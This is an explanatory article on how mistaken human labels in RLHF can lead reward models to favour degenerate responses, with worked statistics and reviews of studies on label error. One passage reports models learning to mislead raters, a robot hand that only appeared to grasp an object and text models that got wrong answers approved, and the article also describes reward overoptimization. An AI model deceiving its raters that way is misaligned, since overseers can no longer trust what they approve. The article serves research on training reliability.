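# Rating errors in RLHF: how mistaken human labels can reward degenerate responses

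## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. Suppose a rater sees the question "Why is the sky blue?" with two responses. One explains the scattering of sunlight in four clear sentences, and the other repeats the word "blue" two hundred times. The rater means to pick the explanation but clicks the wrong button. The training data now contain a record that ranks the repeated word above the explanation, and nothing distinguishes it from the thousands of correct records around it.

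How much a rating error matters depends on how the ratings are used in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described an early version of this training for game-playing programs and simulated robots. People chose between pairs of video clips a second or two long, and about an hour of such choices was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They could recognise a good backflip without having to write a formula for one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a language model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then described models whose summaries of Reddit posts people preferred to the ones the posters had written.

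Stiennon and colleagues describe three steps, which later accounts also use. First, people compare responses from the language model. Then a separate network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Developers often repeat these steps several times, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's responses.

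### Collecting the judgements

A rating is a score for one response, say from 1 to 5. A preference label records which of two responses a rater chose. Ziegler and colleagues started with ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up, because good raters often used the scale differently and scores drifted as raters got used to the model's changing output. When most scores bunched at 7 and 8, a careless rater could also get past the quality filter with a simple strategy. Preference labels avoid most of these problems, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on them as common practice.

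Raters may choose between two buttons or use a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early language-model projects used an eight-point scale, but Lambert explains that developers reduced each answer to a binary signal before training. A strong preference and a hesitant one then count the same, and a rater who reads the scale backwards produces the same label as one who sincerely prefers the worse response.

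Labels are also relative, so a rater may have to pick the less wrong of two wrong responses. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from such pairs. The record about the blue sky wrongly ranks the repeated word above a clear explanation, but by itself it doesn't show whether the repeated word is a good response.

As of 2026, human preference labels are still one of several sources of feedback used in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Other sources include AI models that judge responses in place of people and automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

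### From labels to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can provide. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for a task, while the policy generated two million responses during training. The reward model provides the missing ratings. It is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

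To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. Nearly all the early work used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap in reward into a probability. If A's reward is one unit above B's, raters should choose A about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

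The reward model is then trained to predict the raters' choices. For each pair, its loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.05 when the chosen response is 3 units ahead. Each training step therefore tends to raise the reward of the response the rater chose and lower the reward of the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the resulting score as an absolute measure of worth. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 to every reward would leave each predicted choice unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average reward of the human-written summaries.

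As the gap in reward between two responses grows, the predicted chance that a rater chooses the lower-reward one shrinks towards zero. At a gap of 5 it is below 1%, and at a gap of 10 it is about 1 in 22,000. Raters misclick more often than that. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because the chance of human error does not fall to zero however obvious the right answer is. With that allowance, the predicted probability of any choice never exceeds 95%, and a bizarre click can be explained as an accident. The plain Bradley–Terry model has no separate category for accidents, so it can accommodate a click in favour of the repeated word only as a rare event or as a sign that the repeated word has merit.

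### Optimising the policy

The last step adjusts the policy, written π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy generates to x, and E stands for the average over many such draws. The first term is therefore the policy's average reward. π₀ is the base model, where reinforcement learning starts; in the work of Stiennon and colleagues, it had already been trained to imitate human summaries. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. It equals zero when the two models are identical. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the base model.

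Suppose the base model gives a certain summary with probability 1 in 1,000 and the policy now gives it with probability 1 in 10. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles, so the penalty on this summary would be 0.46. They had scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 over the base model's responses, so the summary would have to score about half a standard deviation better than the alternatives to offset the penalty. With the β of 0.03 that they used for Reddit posts, the penalty would be 0.14.

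Without the penalty (β = 0), the objective is just average reward, and the policy that maximises it writes the highest-scoring response every time. If one misclick had given the repeated word the highest score, that policy would answer every question about the sky with the repeated word. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one response and keeps its output similar to the text the reward model was trained on. In their own experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only the style of a continuation, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

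In one test, the reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews to tell positive text from negative. Without a penalty for drifting from the base model, the policy continued a passage from a novel with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety alone also produced gibberish. The penalty therefore does more than prevent collapse into repetitive output. It also prevents nonsense by keeping the policy close to a model of ordinary English.

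Setting β is a matter of judgement. For a task in which raters rewarded cheerful continuations, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training so that the divergence settled at 10. This left the policy considerable freedom: on a geometric average, its responses were about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the base model. *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's book, reports that developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for training on automatically checkable problems drop the penalty altogether. The policy that maximises the objective has a simple closed form, so the protection a given β provides can be calculated exactly.

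### Degenerate responses, and three ways to reward a bad one

A degenerate response is one that a careful reader would reject at once. The two hundred repetitions of "blue" and the text about sound that flowed easily are both degenerate. A fluent essay with a false date is not, because a careful reader might well miss the date. The definition doesn't depend on the reward, so a degenerate response can still be top-rated.

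Bad responses can earn high rewards for different reasons, which the literature does not always distinguish. A mistaken label, or rating error, is one that the same rater would have given differently had they read the responses correctly and entered their answer correctly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute these errors to limited time, attention or care, and class them as a problem that better practice can reduce but not fully eliminate. In principle, such errors can be identified by showing the rater the same pair again, with time to read. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* uses a broader category of incorrect labels, and lists personal bias among their causes, along with ambiguous context and lack of training. But a biased rater would give the same label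 on a second look, so a label caused by bias is not a rating error in the narrower sense.

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is right. Ziegler and colleagues obtained gibberish even though no person had ever rated such text highly. Their classifier had learned to recognize praise in product reviews, and its scores meant little for text unlike any review. Stiennon and colleagues found a milder case when they asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%, so the model favored length more than the people it was supposed to imitate. They also trained several policies against one reward model, using progressively weaker penalties. Human approval rose at first and then fell while the predicted reward kept rising, until the reward model's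 scores ran opposite to people's preferences. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it can happen without rating errors, though they may well make it worse.

A rater can also read carefully, click the intended button and still be wrong. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters could not tell the difference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar effect with text. People with three to ten minutes per item approved wrong answers more often after the model was trained with RLHF than before, although the model had become no better at the tasks. Critics dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to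 Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They attribute much of the result to bugs in the training set-up and say they found no support for the claim after correcting one of the experiments, but they do not contest that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

It is not always clear whether a rating is a mistake. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on human labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred the copies to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time. The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and some raters may have checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Nobody asked whether they would have changed their minds after a slower reading.

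A degenerate response is one that a careful reader rejects on sight, such as a single word repeated over and over. The border between a rating mistake and a considered judgement hardly matters for these responses, because no considered judgement would rank the repeated word above an explanation. If a reward model trained on human labels gives such a response a high reward, either a rater made a mistake or the reward model itself made an error.

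## How rating errors arise and how common they are

A rater who picks a repeated word over a clear explanation has usually made an ordinary mistake, such as skimming the text or clicking on the wrong side of the screen. The effect on training depends on whether such mistakes follow a pattern. Random errors occur regardless of what the response contains, and they tend to average out when there are enough correct labels. Systematic errors recur whenever a response has a certain feature, such as great length or a confident tone, so a reward model can learn them as if they were preferences. The survey in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement among raters to the text, the task and the rater. It also distinguishes random from systematic variation, on the grounds that only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn.

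### How a label comes out wrong

In a misclick, the rater has read both responses and knows which is better, but presses the wrong button. Misclicks don't depend on the text, so they are random as long as the rating tool shuffles which response appears on which side. If the tool always put the newer model's response on the right, a habit of clicking right would favour that model. Position can also affect the judgement itself. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a classic experiment in which people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

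A rater who reads the scale backwards marks the worse response as better in every clear comparison until they notice. These errors are systematic within that rater's labels, but if the developer assigns pairs at random, they are scattered across the dataset and look much like random flips. The errors include the pairs with the largest differences in quality, where a careful rater would have been most certain.

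Skimming is partly random, since attention can lapse on any item, but raters are more likely to skim long responses and may then mistake length for thoroughness. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* observes that learned rewards often depend more on length, or on agreement with the user, than on factual correctness. It attributes much of this to raters who are biased or lack the knowledge or resources to judge well. Misreading can explain only part of the pattern, since a rater who doesn't know the right answer can misjudge a response even after reading it carefully.

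A display that cuts off long responses causes systematic errors even when raters read every word on the screen. Suppose the display shows only the first 100 words, and a response spends those words explaining the scattering of sunlight, then degenerates into repeating "blue blue blue". The rater sees a good answer and picks it. Other raters using the same display would make the same choice, so collecting more labels for the pair would not expose the mistake.

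Fatigue makes the other errors more frequent because tired raters skim more and click less carefully. If the pairs come in random order, the extra mistakes affect all kinds of responses, though probably long and difficult ones most.

When two responses are nearly equal and the tool offers only A or B, a rater with no preference may choose at random or may systematically favor a trivial detail, such as a bulleted list. Neither is clearly a rating error, because there is no right label, and the same rater could choose A one day and B the next without making a mistake.

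Raters who misunderstand their instructions make systematic errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word "helpful" as an example. One rater may understand it as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. Each can apply their interpretation so consistently that asking them the same question twice would not expose the problem. Rewarding sympathy is an error if the developer defined "helpful" as informative, but only a difference in interpretation if the developer left the word undefined.

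### Errors after the choice

Software can also record a correct rating wrongly. One such fault escaped notice in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose ratings came from an AI model, not from people. Argilla, which published a corrected version, sorted the chosen responses by highest rating, browsed through them, and found a strong mismatch in the recorded overall scores. In an edit to the project's documentation, dvilasuero put the number of problematic examples at about 2,000. Wu describes a much larger effect, with the corrected ratings changing the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The counts probably differ because the correction replaced the overall scores with another type of rating throughout the dataset, which could change the preferred response even where the original score had no fault.

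Raters may not catch such an error even if the tool shows them their choice again. Wu tested something close to this with 50 people recruited online. Each compared pairs of AI responses, picked the better one and then explained the choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

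Wu's 91% is the share of swaps that raters failed to notice, not the rate at which they make mistakes. It suggests that raters could easily miss a misclick on a confirmation page. However, the swaps were easier to miss because the explanation page did not show the two responses side by side, and many of the pairs were probably closely matched. Wu did not test degenerate responses separately, and a rater would presumably notice two hundred repetitions of "blue" presented as their own choice.

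### Checking human labels against eight reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for unreliable labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between chatbot responses, some concerning helpfulness and others harmlessness. They counted how many of eight reward models, all of which scored well on a standard benchmark, agreed with each human label. All eight agreed with 37.07% of the labels, four to seven with 37.16%, one to three with 18.66%, and none with 7.11%.

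To learn what lay behind these numbers, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups and had three new annotators judge all 160. The annotators could answer that both responses were good or both bad, options the original raters had lacked, and they explained their answers in writing. The researchers then examined three sets of doubtful cases: pairs on which all eight models and a majority of the new annotators opposed the original label, pairs that a majority called "both bad", and pairs from groups in which the annotators often disagreed. They sorted the causes into six sources, with these shares in each set:

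| Source of unreliability | All eight models opposed the label | "Both bad" | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good response | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
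| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original rater chose the response that advised talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed, while all eight models rated the other response, which recommended a dog bed and toys, as better. The rater's choice looks like a mistake, although the rater may have found the answer funny. Other categories of disagreement involve no mistake. For instance, annotators differed over whether a direct answer was better than a follow-up question. When both responses gave harmful advice, the original rater still had to pick one.

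The 64% is a share of the doubtful cases in the first column, not of the whole dataset. Yeh and colleagues write at one point that 64% of human mistakes fall in the no-agreement group, but their table does not support that, because its percentages add up to 100 within each column. If the sample was typical, mislabelled pairs in the no-agreement group make up at most 64% of 7.11%, or about 4.6% of HH-RLHF. The total across the dataset could be higher, because a misclick between two similar responses would probably split the committee and put the pair in another group. "Mislabelled" here means that the new annotators thought the rejected response was clearly better. It does not necessarily mean that the original raters slipped, since nobody went back to ask them what had happened.

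### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Careful raters can disagree about the same responses even when they enter their answers correctly. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes by participants and administrators, but as information worth keeping when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

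Much of the disagreement in preference data seems to be legitimate in this way. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that kept each rater's separate answer. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers examined samples by hand and concluded that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts had influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made the better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53, so sensible people could easily disagree about which was better.

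In the samples, 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other involved faults in the responses themselves, such as invented facts or degenerate output. Some disagreements fell into more than one category. Zhang and colleagues note that such faults can be hard to detect, so some of these disagreements may well have arisen because one rater missed what another saw. But they inferred the causes from the texts, and a rater who preferred the longer necklace answer might have liked detail or might have only skimmed it.

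A small calculation shows how far agreement and error can come apart. Suppose a question has one clear answer and each of two raters independently gets it wrong 5% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

If two raters compare the same pairs of responses and each independently makes an error 5% of the time, they agree 90.5% of the time. Agreement in early RLHF datasets was much lower. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% agreement with the preferences collected for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, and 73% between annotators on general instruction-following tasks. If every question had had a clear answer and all disagreement had come from independent errors, each rater would have had to be wrong about 14% of the time to produce the first figure and about 16% to produce the second.

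But the same agreement can arise with far fewer errors. Suppose raters err 5% of the time on pairs with a clear answer and split evenly on toss-ups. They would then agree 76% of the time if about 36% of the pairs were toss-ups. If they erred only 1% of the time, about 46% would have to be toss-ups. The agreement rate is equally consistent with all of these explanations.

Two raters who see the same truncated response may also agree on a label and both be wrong, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Low agreement can have causes other than carelessness.

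Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators for HH-RLHF. His own participants matched the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time, while random guessing would have matched 50%. The similarity of the paired responses may partly explain the low agreement. Shen and colleagues found many more pairs of similar responses in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, and they cite earlier work in which agreement fell as two responses became closer in quality.

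### Two measurements from 2026

The highest recent estimates come from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses optimal transport to train reward models that leave out suspect labels, but it estimates how many labels are suspect with Cleanlab, a software tool that compares the recorded labels with a model's predictions and flags likely mistakes. No person checked the flagged labels.

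| Dataset | Source of labels | Label examined | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | Overall score, 1 to 10 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Choice between two responses | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | Choice between two responses | 47.77% |

SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, consists of pairs of Reddit replies. The flagged labels were choices for SHP and HH-RLHF and scores for the other three datasets, although PKU-SafeRLHF also records choices. SHP and HH-RLHF have by far the highest rates of flagged labels, and the form of the label may explain much of the gap. Pan and colleagues train models to score one response at a time, but a choice only indicates which of two responses was better. If a rater picks the less bad of two bad answers, that answer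 gets a favourable label even though it is poor when judged alone. An algorithm could then flag the label although the rater made no mistake.

The 38.97% figure is also hard to explain as a rate of random slips. If that share of the labels had been reversed at random, even a model that always picked the better response would match only about 61% of the recorded labels. Yet a model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the original HH-RLHF data matched 72% of the labels in its test set. Systematic errors remain possible, because a model can learn to predict them. The flags are useful for choosing which labels to inspect, but they do not distinguish misclicks from choices between responses of similar quality or from judgements that the model failed to capture.

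Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether annotators gave consistent scores in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared the scores each person gave to pairs of prompts with similar meanings. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of essentially the same request. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

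The 18.6% figure measures how much the majority label depends on who is in the pool of raters. It does not show that 18.6% of the labels were wrong or that the filtered majority was right, since a person who reads the scale backwards every time is consistent and would pass the filter. The raters were also judging the harmfulness of prompts, a question on which people's values differ, rather than choosing between a good response and a degenerate one.

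More consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than less consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, and they report that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. But the difference in scores alone does not rule out inattention, because carelessness can also push scores in one direction. If careful raters give a prompt 90, someone who answers at random will average about 50 and appear more permissive.

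### Misreadings and misclicks on their own

None of these studies measured how often raters misread a response or enter the wrong answer, and there seems to be no published rate for either. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer in their 2017 model. The closest to a separate count comes from a small part of Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions.

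They attributed 25 of these cases to the absence of any real preference. In one, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 seemed to be judgements made up on the spot, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion. The remaining four looked like careless reading or confusion about the task. In two of those four, the chatbot had repeated the user's words. One of these responses scored 1 and 47 on different occasions, and the other scored 50 and 91.

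The echoed responses are clearly degenerate, so a score of 91 is a rating error, but it doesn't establish how often such errors occur. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases because the scores conflicted, and they warn that the cases can't be used to estimate how common each cause is overall. They also had to infer what the annotators were thinking. A score of 10 for a polite greeting, for example, could have been entered by mistake.

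To measure rating errors directly, researchers could have raters repeat earlier comparisons and explain any label they changed. Wu's experiment suggests hiding the earlier answers, because people readily defend a choice they never made. The study would also have to be large. If raters misclicked once in 1,000 labels, researchers would need about 10,000 repeated pairs to expect ten misclicks. They would need many more to learn how often raters choose a degenerate response, because few pairs would include one.

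## How a wrong label becomes a high reward

A rating error affects the policy only through the reward that developers fit to the labels. The damage depends largely on how many correct labels cover the same or similar responses. The arithmetic is easiest for a table that stores a separate reward for every response, because a label on one response then has no effect on the reward for similar ones.

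### Scores from 0 to 1

Suppose raters score responses from 0 to 1, and a worthless response deserves 0. Each rater independently misrates it as 1 with probability ε. If the developer fits the reward table by minimising squared error, the stored reward is the average of the recorded scores. Over k ratings, this average has a mean of ε and a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)/k). With ε = 1% and 1,000 ratings, the worthless response gets a reward of about 0.01, give or take 0.003, and any decent response gets a higher reward.

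With only one rating, the expected score is still 0.01, but the recorded score must be 0 or 1. With probability ε, a rating error makes it 1, and the worthless response ties with the best response in the dataset. If 10,000 worthless responses receive one rating each, about 100 of them will have a score of 1. Those 100 affect training far more than the 9,900 correct zeros, because training moves the policy towards high scores.

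Collecting three ratings per response would cut the chance of a perfect average to ε³, or one in a million, if the raters made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes are not independent when a truncated display misleads all of them.

### Many comparisons of the same pair

Preference labels need a little more algebra. Let Δ be the true gap in reward between two responses, so that under the Bradley–Terry model raters prefer the better one with probability p = σ(Δ). Then suppose that a random error flips each label with probability ε. The better response now wins this share of the recorded comparisons:

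p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(p′/(1 − p′)). If ε is below one half, p′ exceeds one half whenever p does, so the better response keeps the higher reward. But p′ is at most 1 − ε, so the learned gap is at most ln((1 − ε)/ε).

| Flip rate ε | Learned gap when the true gap is 1 | When it is 3 | When it is 10 | Upper limit |
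|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 2.82 | 4.59 | 4.60 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 2.28 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At low flip rates, label errors barely change a small reward gap but greatly shrink a large one. If 5% of labels are flipped, a clear explanation that should score 10 units above a repeated word scores only 2.94 above it. This rate matches the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, since half of random answers are right by chance. Allowing for these errors removes the limit on the gap, and robust losses use the same idea.

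The limit applies only to responses that raters compare directly. If they compare the explanation only with a mediocre answer, and the mediocre answer only with the repeated word, the two gaps can add up to 5.89 at the same flip rate.

The flip rate ε also varies from pair to pair. Pan and colleagues note that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. The formula still works if each pair has its own ε. But when most raters make the same mistake on a pair, ε exceeds one half and the worse response gets the higher reward.

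### Only one comparison

If the better response wins w out of k comparisons, the reward gap that best fits the data is ln(w/(k − w)). When it wins all of them, the denominator is zero and the gap is infinite. With a single comparison, the best-fitting gap is always infinite in favor of the recorded winner, whether the label is right or wrong, because the loss −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap grows.

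Labeling the same pair several times and taking the majority makes a wrong order much less likely. For a pair with an obvious answer and a flip rate of 5%, one label gives the wrong order 5% of the time, a majority of three labels does so 0.7% of the time, and a majority of ten about once in 360,000. But Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) observe in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference datasets often contain one label, or at most a few, for each pair of responses.

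*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a three-option example to show what can go wrong. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2, but only one between options 1 and 3.

Option 1 should beat option 2 in about 731 of the thousand comparisons, which gives a learned reward gap of about 1, matching the true gap. Option 3 wins its only comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If it does, its learned reward is infinitely higher than option 1's, and a policy trained on these rewards chooses option 3 every time and earns a true reward of zero. Zhu and colleagues analyse a policy without a KL penalty, but no finite penalty could offset an infinite reward.

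The 0.27 comes from the ordinary randomness of the Bradley–Terry model when two options differ by only one unit, not from a rating error. For a degenerate response that should score 10 units lower, this randomness would almost never produce wrong labels, so misclicks would probably be the main cause of them. With a misclick rate of 1%, the failure would be much rarer than in the example, but just as severe when it happened.

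A larger dataset doesn't help if the extra comparisons all go to the common options. Zhu and colleagues let the total number of comparisons, n, grow while each one has only a 1/n chance of involving option 3. For any n of at least 500, option 3 has at least a 36% chance of appearing exactly once, and it wins that comparison at least 26% of the time. The chance of failure therefore stays above 9% however large n becomes. With more than three options, failure can become almost certain. If 300 poor responses each appear in one comparison and raters make errors 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one wrongly wins.

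### Keeping the rewards finite

Developers stop training long before any gap becomes infinite. The gradient from a pair shrinks as its gap grows, so the gap increases roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For an isolated comparison, reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching a gap of 5.

Stopping training early also favours responses with more evidence behind them. Zhu and colleagues show that if all rewards start out equal, one training step makes each reward proportional to the option's wins minus its losses. In their example, option 1 would have about 461 more wins than losses even after losing to option 3, which would have only one more win than losses, so option 1 would still rank first. They suggest this is why developers often train reward models for only one or two passes through the data. However, a decent option with thousands of comparisons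 can outrank an excellent one with only ten.

Regularisation, which penalises extreme values, has a similar effect. If the loss includes an extra term of 0.05 times the square of the gap, a single comparison produces a gap of about 1.6, while a thousand unanimous comparisons produce one of about 7.2. A single misclick still gives the wrong response a higher reward, but only by a modest amount, and the size of that gap matters once the KL penalty is applied.

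Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels during training. After each pass through the data, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's current prediction. In their neural-network experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. If a label is 1, meaning that A certainly won, but the model still gives A only a 50% chance, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the prediction stays at 50%, the label drops to about 0.55 after another pass.

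The model learns the reward gap between two responses before their labels move far toward 50%, provided the pair has many comparisons. With few comparisons, the labels approach 50% first and the gap stays close to zero. This reduces the effect of a single misclick, but also of a single correct label marking a strange response as bad. The stopping point matters too, because Zhu and colleagues prove that all the rewards become equal if the process runs until nothing changes.

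They tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied both the labels and the measure of true quality. With ordinary training, the reward model began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and the policy's true reward fell after a few thousand steps. With smoothing, the true reward kept rising. The labels contained Bradley–Terry randomness but no simulated misclicks, so the experiment is more direct evidence that thin coverage causes this failure than that the method corrects for rating errors.

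### What a neural reward model changes

A neural reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so a label for one text also changes the rewards of similar texts. If raters have repeatedly preferred clear explanations to repetitive text, those correct labels tend to counteract one misclick in favour of "blue blue blue", even if nobody else has rated that exact response.

A mislabelled pair has more influence than a correct one, because each label pushes the model in proportion to the probability it currently gives to the opposite choice. If the model already scores explanations 3 units above repetitive text, a correct label has a weight of about 0.05 and a flipped label has a weight of 0.95, so it takes about twenty correct labels to balance one error. This is also why the gap stops growing at 2.94 when there are nineteen correct labels for every wrong one.

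Some evidence suggests that neural reward models do not fit every individual label. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined a 435-million-parameter reward model whose training data included HH-RLHF. In 26% of that dataset's pairs, the trained model still gave the higher reward to the response that the human had rejected. A table with a separate reward for every response could have matched almost all of those labels.

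Revel and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to label each response as helpful or harmless, and derived its preferences from the answers. Its preference matched the human label for 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as the humans did both before and after training, but for only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked the opposite way both times. We would expect this gap if correct labels for similar pairs had outweighed mistaken ones. But the two models may also share biases that the human raters lacked, and a small reward model may have failed to learn some valid preferences.

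A reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so a wrong label can also affect the rewards of other responses. If the training data contain only one comparison with repetitive text and its label is wrong, no similar examples can correct the error. The model may then give higher rewards to other repetitive responses, including answers to prompts that no rater saw. Systematic errors spread even more easily. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulates such errors by flipping labels according to response length, so that the mislabelled pairs all favour shorter answers.

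Even random label errors can make a reward model rely more on a surface feature such as length. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, at which point the labels contain no information about quality. Wu describes the model as ordering responses by length, but a correlation of 0.39 is moderate and much weaker than that description implies.

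### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen and colleagues tested how much random label error reward models can tolerate. They flipped a chosen share of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models on them, starting from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They then measured how often each reward model scored the preferred response higher in a separate evaluation set. The table shows accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved. LMSYS is a collection of votes on chatbot answers.

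| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is stable until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. Most of the results fit this conclusion, but they are given as percentages of the best accuracy, which can make a loss look small. If a model's best accuracy on HH-RLHF were 72%, as in the test by Yeh and colleagues, random guessing would score 69% on this scale, and the 78.9% for Llama 2 7B would mean an actual accuracy of about 57%.

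The models' confidence changed much more than their accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the preferred response would win moved towards 50%. This matches the formula for repeated comparisons, in which random flips shrink the reward gap between two responses but don't change which one is ahead. Accuracy depends only on which response is ahead, so a lead of 0.1 is scored the same as a lead of 10.

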